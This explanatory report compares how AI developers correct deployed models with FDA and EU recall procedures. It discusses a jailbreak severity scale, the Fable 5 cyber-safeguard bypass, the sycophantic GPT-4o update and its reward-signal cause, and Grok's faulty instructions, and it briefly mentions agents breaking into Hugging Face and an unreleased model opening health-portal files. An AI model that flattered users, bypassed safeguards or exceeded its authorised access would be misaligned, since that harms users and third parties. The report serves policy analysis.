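A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic took its model Claude Fable 5 offline during a dispute with the US government over a reported jailbreak. When the model returned, the company said the industry had no consistent way to assess such findings. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic was working on a shared rubric with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic then published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, and asked for criticism. It also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

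The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow. The top score requires output that is at the level of a domain expert or significantly speeds up experts' work, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the model produces many answers and only an expert can pick out the few that work, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

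Breadth of capability gain measures how many targets, tasks or types of attack a technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponization concerns the effort and skill needed to turn the technique into a working attack. The assessor assumes the attacker already knows the technique and gives a higher score if the model does more of the remaining work.

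Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, can score zero.

One of the two rules limiting the arithmetic is that a jailbreak with zero capability gain is graded CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad, easy or public it is. This makes sense because safeguards often block harmless requests too. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safety classifiers to refuse some benign security work as a margin of safety, so a jailbreak that only recovers that work gives an attacker no added capability.

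Under the other rule, assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the rubric underestimates the real risk, but they may not lower it. They might raise it because a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, the developer has no quick remedy, or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another. A developer with a commercial interest in a low grade therefore cannot lower the calculated level, although it can still choose low scores on the axes.

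Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model found it today, the gain would be zero and the grade CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The minimum rule prevents an assessor from lowering a score within one assessment, but the example also shows that a new assessment against newer tools can produce a lower score. Grades therefore need dates, and a technique that scored high last year may need reassessing before anyone acts on its score.

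A few weeks earlier, Ben Hayum had proposed a different test in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank CNAS. It judges jailbreaks by universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality and diffusion correspond roughly to Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. Unlocks covers how dangerous the content is, including whether people could already get it elsewhere. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, separates a jailbreak that works for a single reply from one that holds through a long conversation or a long agent task. That seems a useful addition, because an attacker who can keep an agent working on a harmful task for hours gains more than one who gets a single bad answer.

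Hayum would also have the government do the grading. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency would take in reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other developers' models and assess its severity. The government would then choose a response to match, from a patch to cutting off public access. Anthropic's draft gives developers and governments a common vocabulary but appoints no independent assessor, so developers could grade jailbreaks of their own models.

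### Grading the GPT-4o update

If a committee had applied the FDA's six factors to OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, it would have had little evidence of injuries so far, since OpenAI's account describes the model's behaviour and not documented harm to particular people. Existing conditions would have mattered more. A person in a manic episode may be unusually vulnerable to a chatbot that praises every plan, and may not notice that anything is wrong. The groups at greatest risk would include people in a mental health crisis and teenagers, most of whom use the product without supervision.

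Most users would have suffered little or no harm, but a few might have been severely harmed, for example if the model encouraged someone to stop taking a necessary medicine. The likelihood of serious harm to any one user would have been small but unknown. A remedy was available immediately because OpenAI still had the previous version.

Class II seems the best fit because it includes cases where the probability of serious harm is remote. But this grade describes the risk to each person exposed and gives little indication of the total number of people harmed. If one user in a million came to serious harm, most people would call the probability remote. Among 300 million users, 300 would still be seriously harmed. These figures are hypothetical, but the problem is a practical one for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

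The FDA partly makes up for this separately from the grade, by considering both the hazard and how widely the firm has distributed the product when it reviews how far down the distribution chain a recall should reach. That decision hardly arises for a hosted model, because a rollback reaches all users of the chat app together. The number of people exposed would therefore have no obvious place in the procedure for AI models unless a regulator used it to set the grade or the deadline for action.

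OpenAI thought the update bad enough to withdraw within days, but Anthropic's scale would grade it CJS-0. Nobody had to bypass a safeguard, and flattery gives a hacker no new capability, so the scoring would end at the first axis. Anthropic designed the scale for cyber jailbreaks, so this is not a fault, but it would be a serious one if developers or journalists started to treat CJS levels as a general measure of how dangerous an AI failure is.

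### Grading the Fable 5 bypass

Researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it.

The narrow description suggests a low score for breadth on the CJS scale. Discoverability is harder to score. Several teams reportedly bypassed the safeguards within days of the release, which suggests that attackers could do the same, but the draft allows a score of zero if the researchers kept their method confidential. Treating confidentiality as equivalent to months of specialist work looks too generous, because it protects the public only until someone else finds the method.

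Capability gain would decide the case. If other widely available models could have produced the same information, the gain would be zero and the finding would be CJS-0 regardless of other factors. If only Fable 5 could have produced it, the grade might be much higher, and an assessor could raise it further. The two sides could therefore apply the same rubric to the same bypass and reach grades several levels apart.

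The FDA's factors do not settle the bypass's class either. They were designed for products that hurt the people who use them, and the committee checks for misuse partly to find out whether the product was at fault. With a jailbreak, the hazard is misuse itself, and the victims are likely to be third parties who have never used the model. "Existing conditions" would have to mean something like unpatched software in a hospital. Likelihood would depend on what attackers choose to do, so past injury rates would be a poor guide. The worksheet lets the committee tick "unknown" for probability, or record that it cannot assess the hazard with the data available, but none of the three classes corresponds to that answer. The bypass would be in Class I if serious harm was reasonably probable and in Class II if it was remote, and the public evidence was not enough to tell which.

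Measuring an attacker's gain against rival products is the most contestable part of Anthropic's method. There is a good argument for it, because attackers can choose their tools. Taking one model offline achieves little if others will do the same job, and it deprives defenders of a tool they use to find and fix flaws. A patient with a faulty pacemaker has no such choice, so nobody would lower the class of a pacemaker recall just because competitors' pacemakers were failing too.

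But the same argument lets standards slip across the whole industry. If one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, every jailbreak of another developer's model gets a lower severity grade, even if it is easy to fix. Each company can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing, even though attackers have gained a great deal from the models as a group. A second grade that ignored rival products and measured what the model lets an attacker do would reveal that gain. That grade would also have stayed the same in the Log4Shell example.

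Neither grade would be reliable unless someone tested the claim. Hayum proposes that a government body reproduce a jailbreak and run it against other developers' models, which would establish the fact in dispute in the Fable 5 case. Testing would take time, though, and a bypass that spreads within days leaves less time than the FDA's average of 32 business days. The recall system can work with a late grade because the manufacturer has normally already started to act. In the Fable 5 case, the company and the government disagreed about whether there was enough of a hazard to act on.

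## How developers correct a live model, and the GPT-4o rollback

A developer that finds a fault in a deployed model can do anything from editing a paragraph of its instructions to switching it off. Device makers have a similar range of remedies, but they must report those that reduce a risk to health. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to do and when, and government orders like the one of June 2026 are rare.

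### The range of measures

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sorted these measures into a systematic list. They worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. The list itself draws heavily on a paper by Shevlane and colleagues (2023), particularly its appendix on deployment safety controls, and has 20 entries in five groups:

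- restrictions on users, such as blocking some accounts or keeping access only for approved ones
- caps on the number of prompts, users or applications
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering answers, shortening the text the model can take in at once, or limiting how far it can act by itself
- restrictions on uses, such as banning high-stakes applications or cutting the model off from tools like a web browser
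- shutdown, which runs from taking the model off the market to destroying it

The list covers only hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to combine measures. In one of their examples, a company learns that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. The company keeps the model running for customers in safety-critical work and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

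The list does not include editing a system prompt, and it presents rollback mainly as a fallback for customers who lose the current model. OpenAI relied on both measures in 2025. Developers have also begun to restrict their own use of new models. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

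The table below lists the main measures roughly in order of how much they take away from users. The speeds are typical, except for the rollback's, which is a figure OpenAI gave.

| Measure | What the developer changes | Speed | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | The standing instructions | Hours | Other behaviour that the instructions steer |
| Classifier update | The filter on requests and answers | Hours for a stricter setting, longer for a new classifier | Legitimate work that resembles misuse |
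| Limits on users or features | Who may use the model, how much and with which tools | Hours | Products that rely on the feature |
| Rollback | The version that answers users | About a day for GPT-4o | Improvements that came with the faulty version |
| Retraining | The weights | Weeks or longer | Any other behaviour, sometimes in ways that tests miss |
| Shutdown | Access for everyone | Minutes to hours | Everything that customers have built on the model |

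Shutdown is the harshest measure and also one of the fastest. Retraining is the slowest, and it may not fully fix the problem. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human ratings can steer a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to give them.

Strict classifiers have a commercial cost. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that biologists joke about how strict the company's biological safeguards are and that rivals sometimes use this in their sales pitches. Limits on use can also do harm, so developers need to decide in advance whom to exempt. In a fictional case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company cuts the number of prompts that users may send per hour after agents built on its model run a campaign to destabilise a small country. It exempts emergency services and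 energy firms, which it had approved beforehand.

A rollback helps only if the older version doesn't have the same fault, and O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once when a developer can't tell whether it does. Customers who choose their own version can also roll back without the developer, though most people who use a chat app can't. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blogger who uses coding agents every day describes going back from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.5 because the newer model had stopped following instructions.

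Shutting a model down is less disruptive when it is new. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientists that made things up, after three days. Hardly anyone had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to shut models down as customers built them into their products, since a sudden loss could break those products, send the customers to a competitor and in some industries cause deaths. They recommended agreeing on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator.

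### How the faulty GPT-4o update passed its tests

The GPT-4o case shows that a developer can run many checks and still release a bad update. OpenAI had issued five major updates to the ChatGPT version of the model in about a year, most of them meant to change its personality or make it more helpful. For each update, OpenAI took a base model already trained on a large body of text, fine-tuned it, and applied reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and OpenAI decides how much weight each one gets.

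For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes involving fresher data and memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations). It tested many of the adjustments separately and then combined them. According to its early assessment, each had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to reward agreement, so the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic.

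As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a user shows ChatGPT a poor business plan, and the model can answer candidly or with flattery. The primary signal scores the candid answer one point higher, while two new signals each score the flattering answer two points higher. If OpenAI adds one new signal with a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer still wins by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If it adds both, each with a fifth of the weight, the candid answer's lead becomes 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 points, so training favours flattery. Testing each change separately would not have revealed the problem.

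The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made any of that work part of the release process, and no test measured sycophancy.

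The trial with a small group of users was an A/B test, in which OpenAI compared their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. That was weak evidence, because one of the measures OpenAI looks at in such tests is the thumbs-up rate, and it had just trained the model to get more thumbs-ups. A higher rate could not show whether the model had become too flattering.

The only warning came from staff who talked to the model before launch, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but a few thought the model "felt" slightly off. The update had good scores, and OpenAI released it despite these impressions. A week later, it called this the wrong decision.

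### The rollback beside a device correction

The update reached all users on Friday, April 25, and OpenAI watched feedback and internal signals for two days before it acted. OpenAI doesn't mention any threshold set beforehand that would have triggered a correction. The prompt edit on Sunday night was a stopgap, and the rollback took a full day because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The first users to get the update had it for about five days. The rollback presumably also removed any improvements, since the update was a single package.

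A device maker would have taken longer and had to do more. It would have reported the correction to the FDA within 10 working days if the fault might endanger health, written to its consignees, checked that they had acted, and kept the recall open until the FDA agreed to close it. OpenAI published its first explanation as the rollback finished and a longer one on May 2, both before a device maker's report would have been due.

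The longer post was also fairly candid. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called the first one "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. But both posts omit some of the facts that a device maker has to report. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but not how many had talked to the faulty version, how many had complained or whether anyone had come to harm.

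No outsider checked the cause either. OpenAI first blamed too much weight on short-term feedback, then, in a second post three days later, several changes acting together. The two explanations are compatible, and OpenAI may well have learned more in between. But it still called the second an "early assessment", and it did not describe an experiment that removed one change at a time to see which mattered. FDA inspectors investigating a serious recall would want to see that kind of experiment.

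The most important difference is that OpenAI's accounts describe no message to individual users, including those who had already acted on the model's answers. Abbott's letter about its glucose sensors, by contrast, told patients how to find out whether theirs was faulty and what to do. Someone whom ChatGPT had encouraged on Saturday to stop taking a medicine would have received more balanced answers by Wednesday, but no notice that Saturday's answer came from a version OpenAI had since withdrawn. A rollback corrects only later conversations, and old ones may stay in the user's history looking as trustworthy as before.

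### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI listed six changes in its second post. It would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good. It would also sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" trial, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, check models more closely against its published principles, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. In its first post, it had promised users a choice of default personalities.

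OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published in August 2025, gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). GPT-5 also came with a choice of personalities. About a week after launch, OpenAI made a small change to warm the model's tone, told users about it, and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In April 2025, it had released a bigger change of tone without announcing it.

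The more important promise, to let testers' doubts stop a launch, is harder to check because outsiders rarely hear about launches that didn't happen. One case that did become public was in September 2026, when OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, over safety concerns raised by its own researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI should have done the same with GPT-4o, although the concern this time was the model's unauthorised behaviour and not its personality. OpenAI was also under far more pressure by then, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The promise about the alpha trial was worded so loosely that it is hard to say what would count as breaking it.

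### Gemini and Grok

In February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini drew historical figures, such as Nazi-era German soldiers, as people of several races. Within days, Google stopped it from making any images of people but left the rest of the chatbot running. In a company post, the executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained that Google had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range made no sense. He added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google could have adjusted the feature while leaving it on, as OpenAI did with its prompt edit. Switching it off meant Google didn't have to guess whether a quick repair would work, but users couldn't make even ordinary pictures of people for about six months. Google began restoring the function in August 2024 with a new image model, starting with paying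 customers.

An instruction edit can cause a fault as well as fix one, as happened with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI removed posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text on X. A few days later, it explained that a change to the code around the model, active for 16 hours, had brought back old instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. The underlying model had not changed, so xAI could fix the fault by deleting the instructions. Developers can edit a system prompt quickly and with little effort, but this also makes editing risky, because a few new sentences can reach every user before anyone has tested them properly.

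xAI's next large correction went less smoothly. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. On January 9 xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Subscribers could still make the harmful images, and critics said the change turned abuse into a premium service. Within a week xAI announced a block, which also applied to subscribers, on editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Journalists who tried Grok's separate app afterwards could still get such images.

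O'Brien and colleagues would classify the paywall as a restriction on users and the later block as a restriction on capabilities. Restricting users makes sense when a developer can tell who is likely to misuse the model, and paying for a subscription is weak evidence of that. The gap between X and the separate app is a separate problem, because a developer may offer one model through several products, and a limit set in one does not apply in the others. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-4o because the faulty version was specific to ChatGPT, so a rollback there was enough.

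### Models held back

A developer can avoid some corrections by holding a model back or letting only a few people use it. In July 2026 OpenAI paused an internal model built for long-horizon tasks, which keep an agent working for hours or days, and later restored it. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. KTVU describes this as halting a rollout, but CBS News reports that OpenAI decided not to release the model, so customers probably never had access to it.

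Anthropic announced two separate holds on November 30, 2026, and some headlines confused them. The better-known one delays pretraining, the long first stage of training a new model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) both describe a delayed release, but Anthropic had not yet begun to train this model. The other hold applies to existing models. Anthropic has put off the general release of some of them until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. It has kept releasing others, including updates to its top Mythos and Fable models, as Scripps News reports.

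Anthropic had done something similar earlier in the year. By Amodei's account, it had its first Mythos models in February but let only a small group of cyber defence partners use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards ready. He said that Anthropic had probably given up a good part of a several-month lead by doing this.

GPT-6.1 Astra and the unreleased Anthropic models come close to stock recovery, since they never went on general release and nobody has to be notified or switch to something else. The early Mythos models fit less well because the partners were using them, more like an experimental device that a few hospitals may use in a trial before it goes on sale. Delaying pretraining resembles a manufacturer postponing a production run. None of these cases is much like a recall, which starts with a product that people already have.

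Holding a model back also avoids most of the commercial harm that O'Brien and colleagues feared. Anthropic's current models stayed available throughout, according to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The Tech Trenches blogger points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution. It is even weaker evidence of how they would react if a company shut down a model that customers were paying for.

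The harder problem is that outsiders cannot easily confirm a hold. As soon as StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its share sale in October. The blogger takes this as a sign that the delay was real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Anthropic also decides when the delay ends, and may extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

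Device makers don't have to report stock recoveries to the FDA either. This is reasonable for a pump, because a faulty pump in the maker's warehouse cannot hurt a patient. The same reasoning works badly for AI models, which may be in heavy use inside the company long before release. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses part of this problem, but it exempts safety and security work, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay names nobody to check that staff observe it. Developers can also lose control of models they have held back. The blogger says that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day in April when Anthropic announced it and declared it too dangerous for the public. In June, an unreleased OpenAI model opened the Australian health portal's files.

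## How regulators restrict, suspend and withdraw drugs and devices

Makers of drugs and devices, like AI developers, begin most corrective actions themselves, but they know a regulator can go further if they refuse. US and EU law set out what the regulator must find before taking each measure, how the firm may object, and what can happen next.

### Why most recalls are voluntary

Of the 3,934 device recalls GAO counted over five years, the FDA ordered none and formally requested one. In another 145 cases, the agency found the problem and told the manufacturer, which then decided to recall the product. The one formal request concerned diagnostic devices that a firm was selling without FDA approval. The agency asked for their removal in a November 2022 warning letter and formally requested a recall in August 2023, and the firm began its recall that month.

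FDA officials usually begin by recommending a recall informally. If the firm refuses, the FDA can warn the public, send a formal request, seize the goods, ask a court for an injunction or, for some products, order a recall. The FDA generally has enough evidence for one of the harsher actions before it sends a formal request. Staff also prepare two press statements in advance, one announcing that the firm has begun a recall and the other that it has refused.

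Under its recall policy, the FDA generally considers a voluntary recall safer for consumers than a seizure when a firm has distributed many lots widely. The firm knows who bought the product and can write to all of them, whereas a seizure removes only the goods that officials can find.

In a voluntary recall, the firm keeps control of the plan. FDA officials told GAO that they can recommend changes but cannot insist on them. In one case, the agency wanted a press notice and the manufacturer did not, so the FDA issued its own warning. In another, a manufacturer proposed changing a device's instructions, but the FDA thought the device should come off the market. The manufacturer agreed to remove it only after emails and several conference calls. GAO recommended that the health department assess whether the FDA needs more authority over voluntary recalls, and the department said it would consider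 this.

### The mandatory device recall

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 gave the FDA the power to order device recalls. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Recall Authority* (1994), this added to existing remedies such as notification, repair, replacement and refund. The mildest of these is a notification order, which makes the firm warn users but does not itself stop sales. The FDA can issue one if a device presents an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health and there is no more practicable way to remove the risk.

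The FDA's *21 CFR Part 810* sets the rules for mandatory device recalls. The agency first gives the firm a chance to consult with it. It must then find a "reasonable probability" that the device would cause death or serious harm to health. Class I recalls use the same wording. Part 810 defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not, but does not make clear whether harm must be likely for each patient or only for at least one of them, which matters for a device with millions of users.

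Once it has made the finding, the FDA can issue a cease distribution and notification order, which must state the grounds for the finding. The firm must immediately stop distributing the device, notify health professionals and facilities such as hospitals, and instruct them to stop using it. The FDA can also demand the number of devices made, in distribution and in patients' homes, and the names and addresses of the firms, facilities and health professionals that received them, but not those of patients.

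The firm can then ask for a hearing, and usually has at least three working days to do so. The hearing should take place within 10 working days of the order. It covers whether the order should stand and whether the FDA should extend it to a recall. The official in charge can refuse a hearing if the firm has raised no genuine dispute about the facts. The firm can also ask for a written review instead of a hearing.

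The recall order comes last, and the FDA has 15 working days after a hearing to decide on it, so a contested order should normally arrive within 25 working days. During that time the device is already off sale, and hospitals have been told not to use it. If the firm does not respond to the first order, the FDA must extend it to a recall within 15 working days. The firm then proposes a recall plan, and the FDA has seven working days to make any changes it considers necessary, which the firm must accept, unlike in a voluntary recall.

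A mandatory recall has limits that a voluntary one does not. The FDA cannot order a firm to recall devices from individual patients, although the firm must make sure that patients are notified. If Abbott had refused to act on its faulty glucose sensors, an order could have cleared them from distributors and clinics but not from people's homes. The FDA also cannot order a recall from hospitals that are unable to replace the device immediately with an equivalent if removing it would be more dangerous than leaving it there, as may be the case with a faulty ventilator.

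The FDA has used its medical device recall authority four times, against a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and not since 1992. The FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Medical Device Recall Authority* (2024) still allows for up to two such actions a year in its paperwork estimates, a figure it calls conservative.

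One explanation is that the threat of an order is enough. GAO found that manufacturers almost always act before the FDA has to order them to. But officials also told GAO that the procedure takes a lot of time and staff, which makes it poorly suited to settling a dispute over the wording of a letter. The power probably does more to make firms start recalls than to make them run recalls well.

### Drugs: control through the approval

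The FDA can order recalls of food, devices, tobacco products, controlled substances, human tissue products and biological products, which include vaccines and gene therapies. Before ordering a recall of a biological product, it must determine that a batch, lot or other quantity presents an imminent or substantial hazard to public health. It has no general power to order recalls of other drugs. If a firm refuses to recall one, the FDA can go to court or act against the drug's approval, without which the firm cannot lawfully sell it.

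Section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to withdraw a drug's approval on grounds that include experience or new data showing that the drug is unsafe under its approved conditions of use, or a lack of substantial evidence that it still works. The agency must first notify the company and offer it a hearing. The company has 30 days to ask for one and 60 days to submit its evidence.

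A contested withdrawal can take years. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial failed to show that it worked. The hearing took place in October 2022, and Makena stayed on the market until the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023.

The same section lets the health secretary suspend approval at once if there is an imminent hazard to public health, with an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary alone can make this decision and may not delegate it to the FDA. Joseph Califano, then the secretary, used the power in 1977 to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood.

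The FDA also has milder measures, which a 2007 law strengthened. If new safety information emerges, it can tell a company to change the drug's label. The company has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed, and if they cannot agree, the FDA can order the change. The most prominent label change is a boxed warning at the top of the prescribing information. The agency can also require a safety programme that limits who may prescribe, dispense or receive a drug. Patients can get isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, only through such a programme.

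### The EU procedures

A national regulator or the European Commission can start an urgent EU procedure for medicines under Article 107i of Directive 2001/83, for example when it is considering suspending a medicine because of safety data. The European Medicines Agency's safety committee (PRAC) collects evidence from the companies and can also hear from doctors and patients. It has 60 days to make a recommendation, or less if the matter is urgent.

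PRAC can recommend no action, further studies, measures to reduce the risk, a change to the terms of the authorisation (a "variation"), suspension, or revocation. A second body then has 30 days to respond. For medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, that body is the agency's main committee on human medicines, and the Commission takes the final decision. For medicines authorised country by country, it is a group of national regulators. If they all agree, each country carries out the decision, and if only a majority agrees, the Commission decides for all the countries.

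A national regulator can suspend a medicine in its own country before the review ends if public health requires immediate action, but it must inform the other countries, the agency and the Commission by the next working day. The Commission can also impose temporary measures during the review.

Under Article 95 of the Medical Device Regulation, a national authority that finds an unacceptable risk in a device tells the manufacturer to correct it by a set deadline. If the manufacturer doesn't take adequate action in time, the authority can restrict, withdraw or recall the device in its own country, and it must notify the Commission and the other member states. They have two months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and every member state must take corresponding action. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified. If it doesn't decide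 within eight months of the original notification, the measure counts as justified.

### What makes the measures graduated

A graduated system needs both a list of measures from mild to severe and a rule for which finding triggers which measure. In medicine, a regulator needs a more serious finding to stop sales of a device than to require a warning, and the firm knows in advance what it would have to disprove. O'Brien and colleagues gave AI developers a list of measures from mild to severe, but it does not specify which finding should trigger each one.

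The procedures also separate urgent measures from lasting ones. A device order stops sales before the hearing and requires a recall only after the firm has had a chance to object. The US emergency suspension and the EU's temporary measures follow the same pattern. Regulators can therefore act on incomplete evidence without deciding the product's future. If the product turns out to be safe, the firm loses only weeks of sales.

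Some of these processes continue even if a company or government does not respond. If a US device maker ignores the first order, it gets a recall order, and an EU country that stays silent for two months is treated as having accepted another member state's measure. By contrast, a company that declines a request to stop selling an ordinary drug in the US can continue until the FDA completes a long withdrawal process, wins in court or persuades the health secretary to declare an emergency.

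European regulators restricted hydroxyethyl starch infusions twice before suspending them. Hospitals gave the infusions to patients who had lost blood, but trials linked them to kidney damage and death in critically ill patients. In 2013 EU regulators ruled out their use in patients with sepsis or critical illness. Studies later showed that doctors were still giving them to such patients. PRAC recommended suspension in 2018, but regulators instead limited supply to accredited hospitals with trained staff. When another study found that misuse had continued, the Commission suspended the products in 2022.

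Regulators studied whether each restriction had worked and used the result to decide the next step. Because each step had to wait for these studies, the process took nine years, and during that time patients continued to receive a treatment that regulators already considered too dangerous for them.

### Elevidys in 2025

Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Doctors give it once, by infusion, using a modified virus to carry a gene into the patient's cells. They cannot remove it afterward, so corrective action can protect only patients who have not yet received it.

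By June 2025 two patients who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a Sarepta gene therapy. Sarepta stopped supplying it for patients who could not walk but continued to ship it for those who could. In July the death of a third person became public. He had a different muscle disease and had received another Sarepta gene therapy in a trial, which used the same type of virus.

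On Friday, July 18, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused, arguing that there was no new safety signal in patients who could walk, and said it would continue to supply them. The FDA announced the request and the refusal that day, and put several of Sarepta's gene therapy trials on hold. On Monday, Sarepta agreed to pause all US shipments from the close of business on July 22.

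The full pause lasted less than a week. The FDA had also been investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys, and concluded that the treatment had not caused it. On July 28 the agency recommended lifting the pause for patients who could walk, and Sarepta resumed shipments to them. In November the FDA approved a new label that limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk and included a boxed warning about liver injury and liver failure.

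The FDA therefore got what it wanted by asking, but it could have ordered a recall of Elevidys, a biological product, if it had found an imminent or substantial hazard. Its regulations also allow it to suspend a biological product's licence when there is a danger to health. Sarepta's executives would have known this over the weekend, and they had several other products that depended on the FDA's goodwill.

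The informal route was probably faster than a mandatory procedure would have been, and it was easier to reverse, but it gave outsiders less to examine. Had Elevidys been a device, the FDA would have had to find that serious harm was more likely than not and state its grounds in an order, and Sarepta could have challenged those grounds at a hearing. Instead, the FDA never had to show that a death after a different treatment justified stopping shipments to children who could walk, and Sarepta never had to prove in a formal proceeding that Elevidys was safe for those children. The eventual label supports the company's distinction between the two groups, but it also carries the FDA's strongest warning about the liver risk.

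### How often regulators use each measure

Few new drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, but new warnings are common. Downing and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, counting withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the products had at least one of these events, and three were withdrawn. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

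Newer or narrower counts give similar results. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026) covers cancer drugs given early approval based on preliminary evidence of benefit. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (2022) covers US drugs for rare diseases, *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* (2014) covers new medicines in the EU, and *How safe are new drugs?* (2014) covers Canada.

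| Medicines | Number | With a safety action | Withdrawn for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US drugs and biological products, approved 2001–2010 | 222 | 71 (32%) | 3 |
| US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | 52 | 36 (69%) | 2 |
| US drugs for rare diseases, 1999–2018 | 214 | 148 (69%) | 0 |
| New EU medicines, approved 2001–2010 | 185 | 53 (29%) | 5 |
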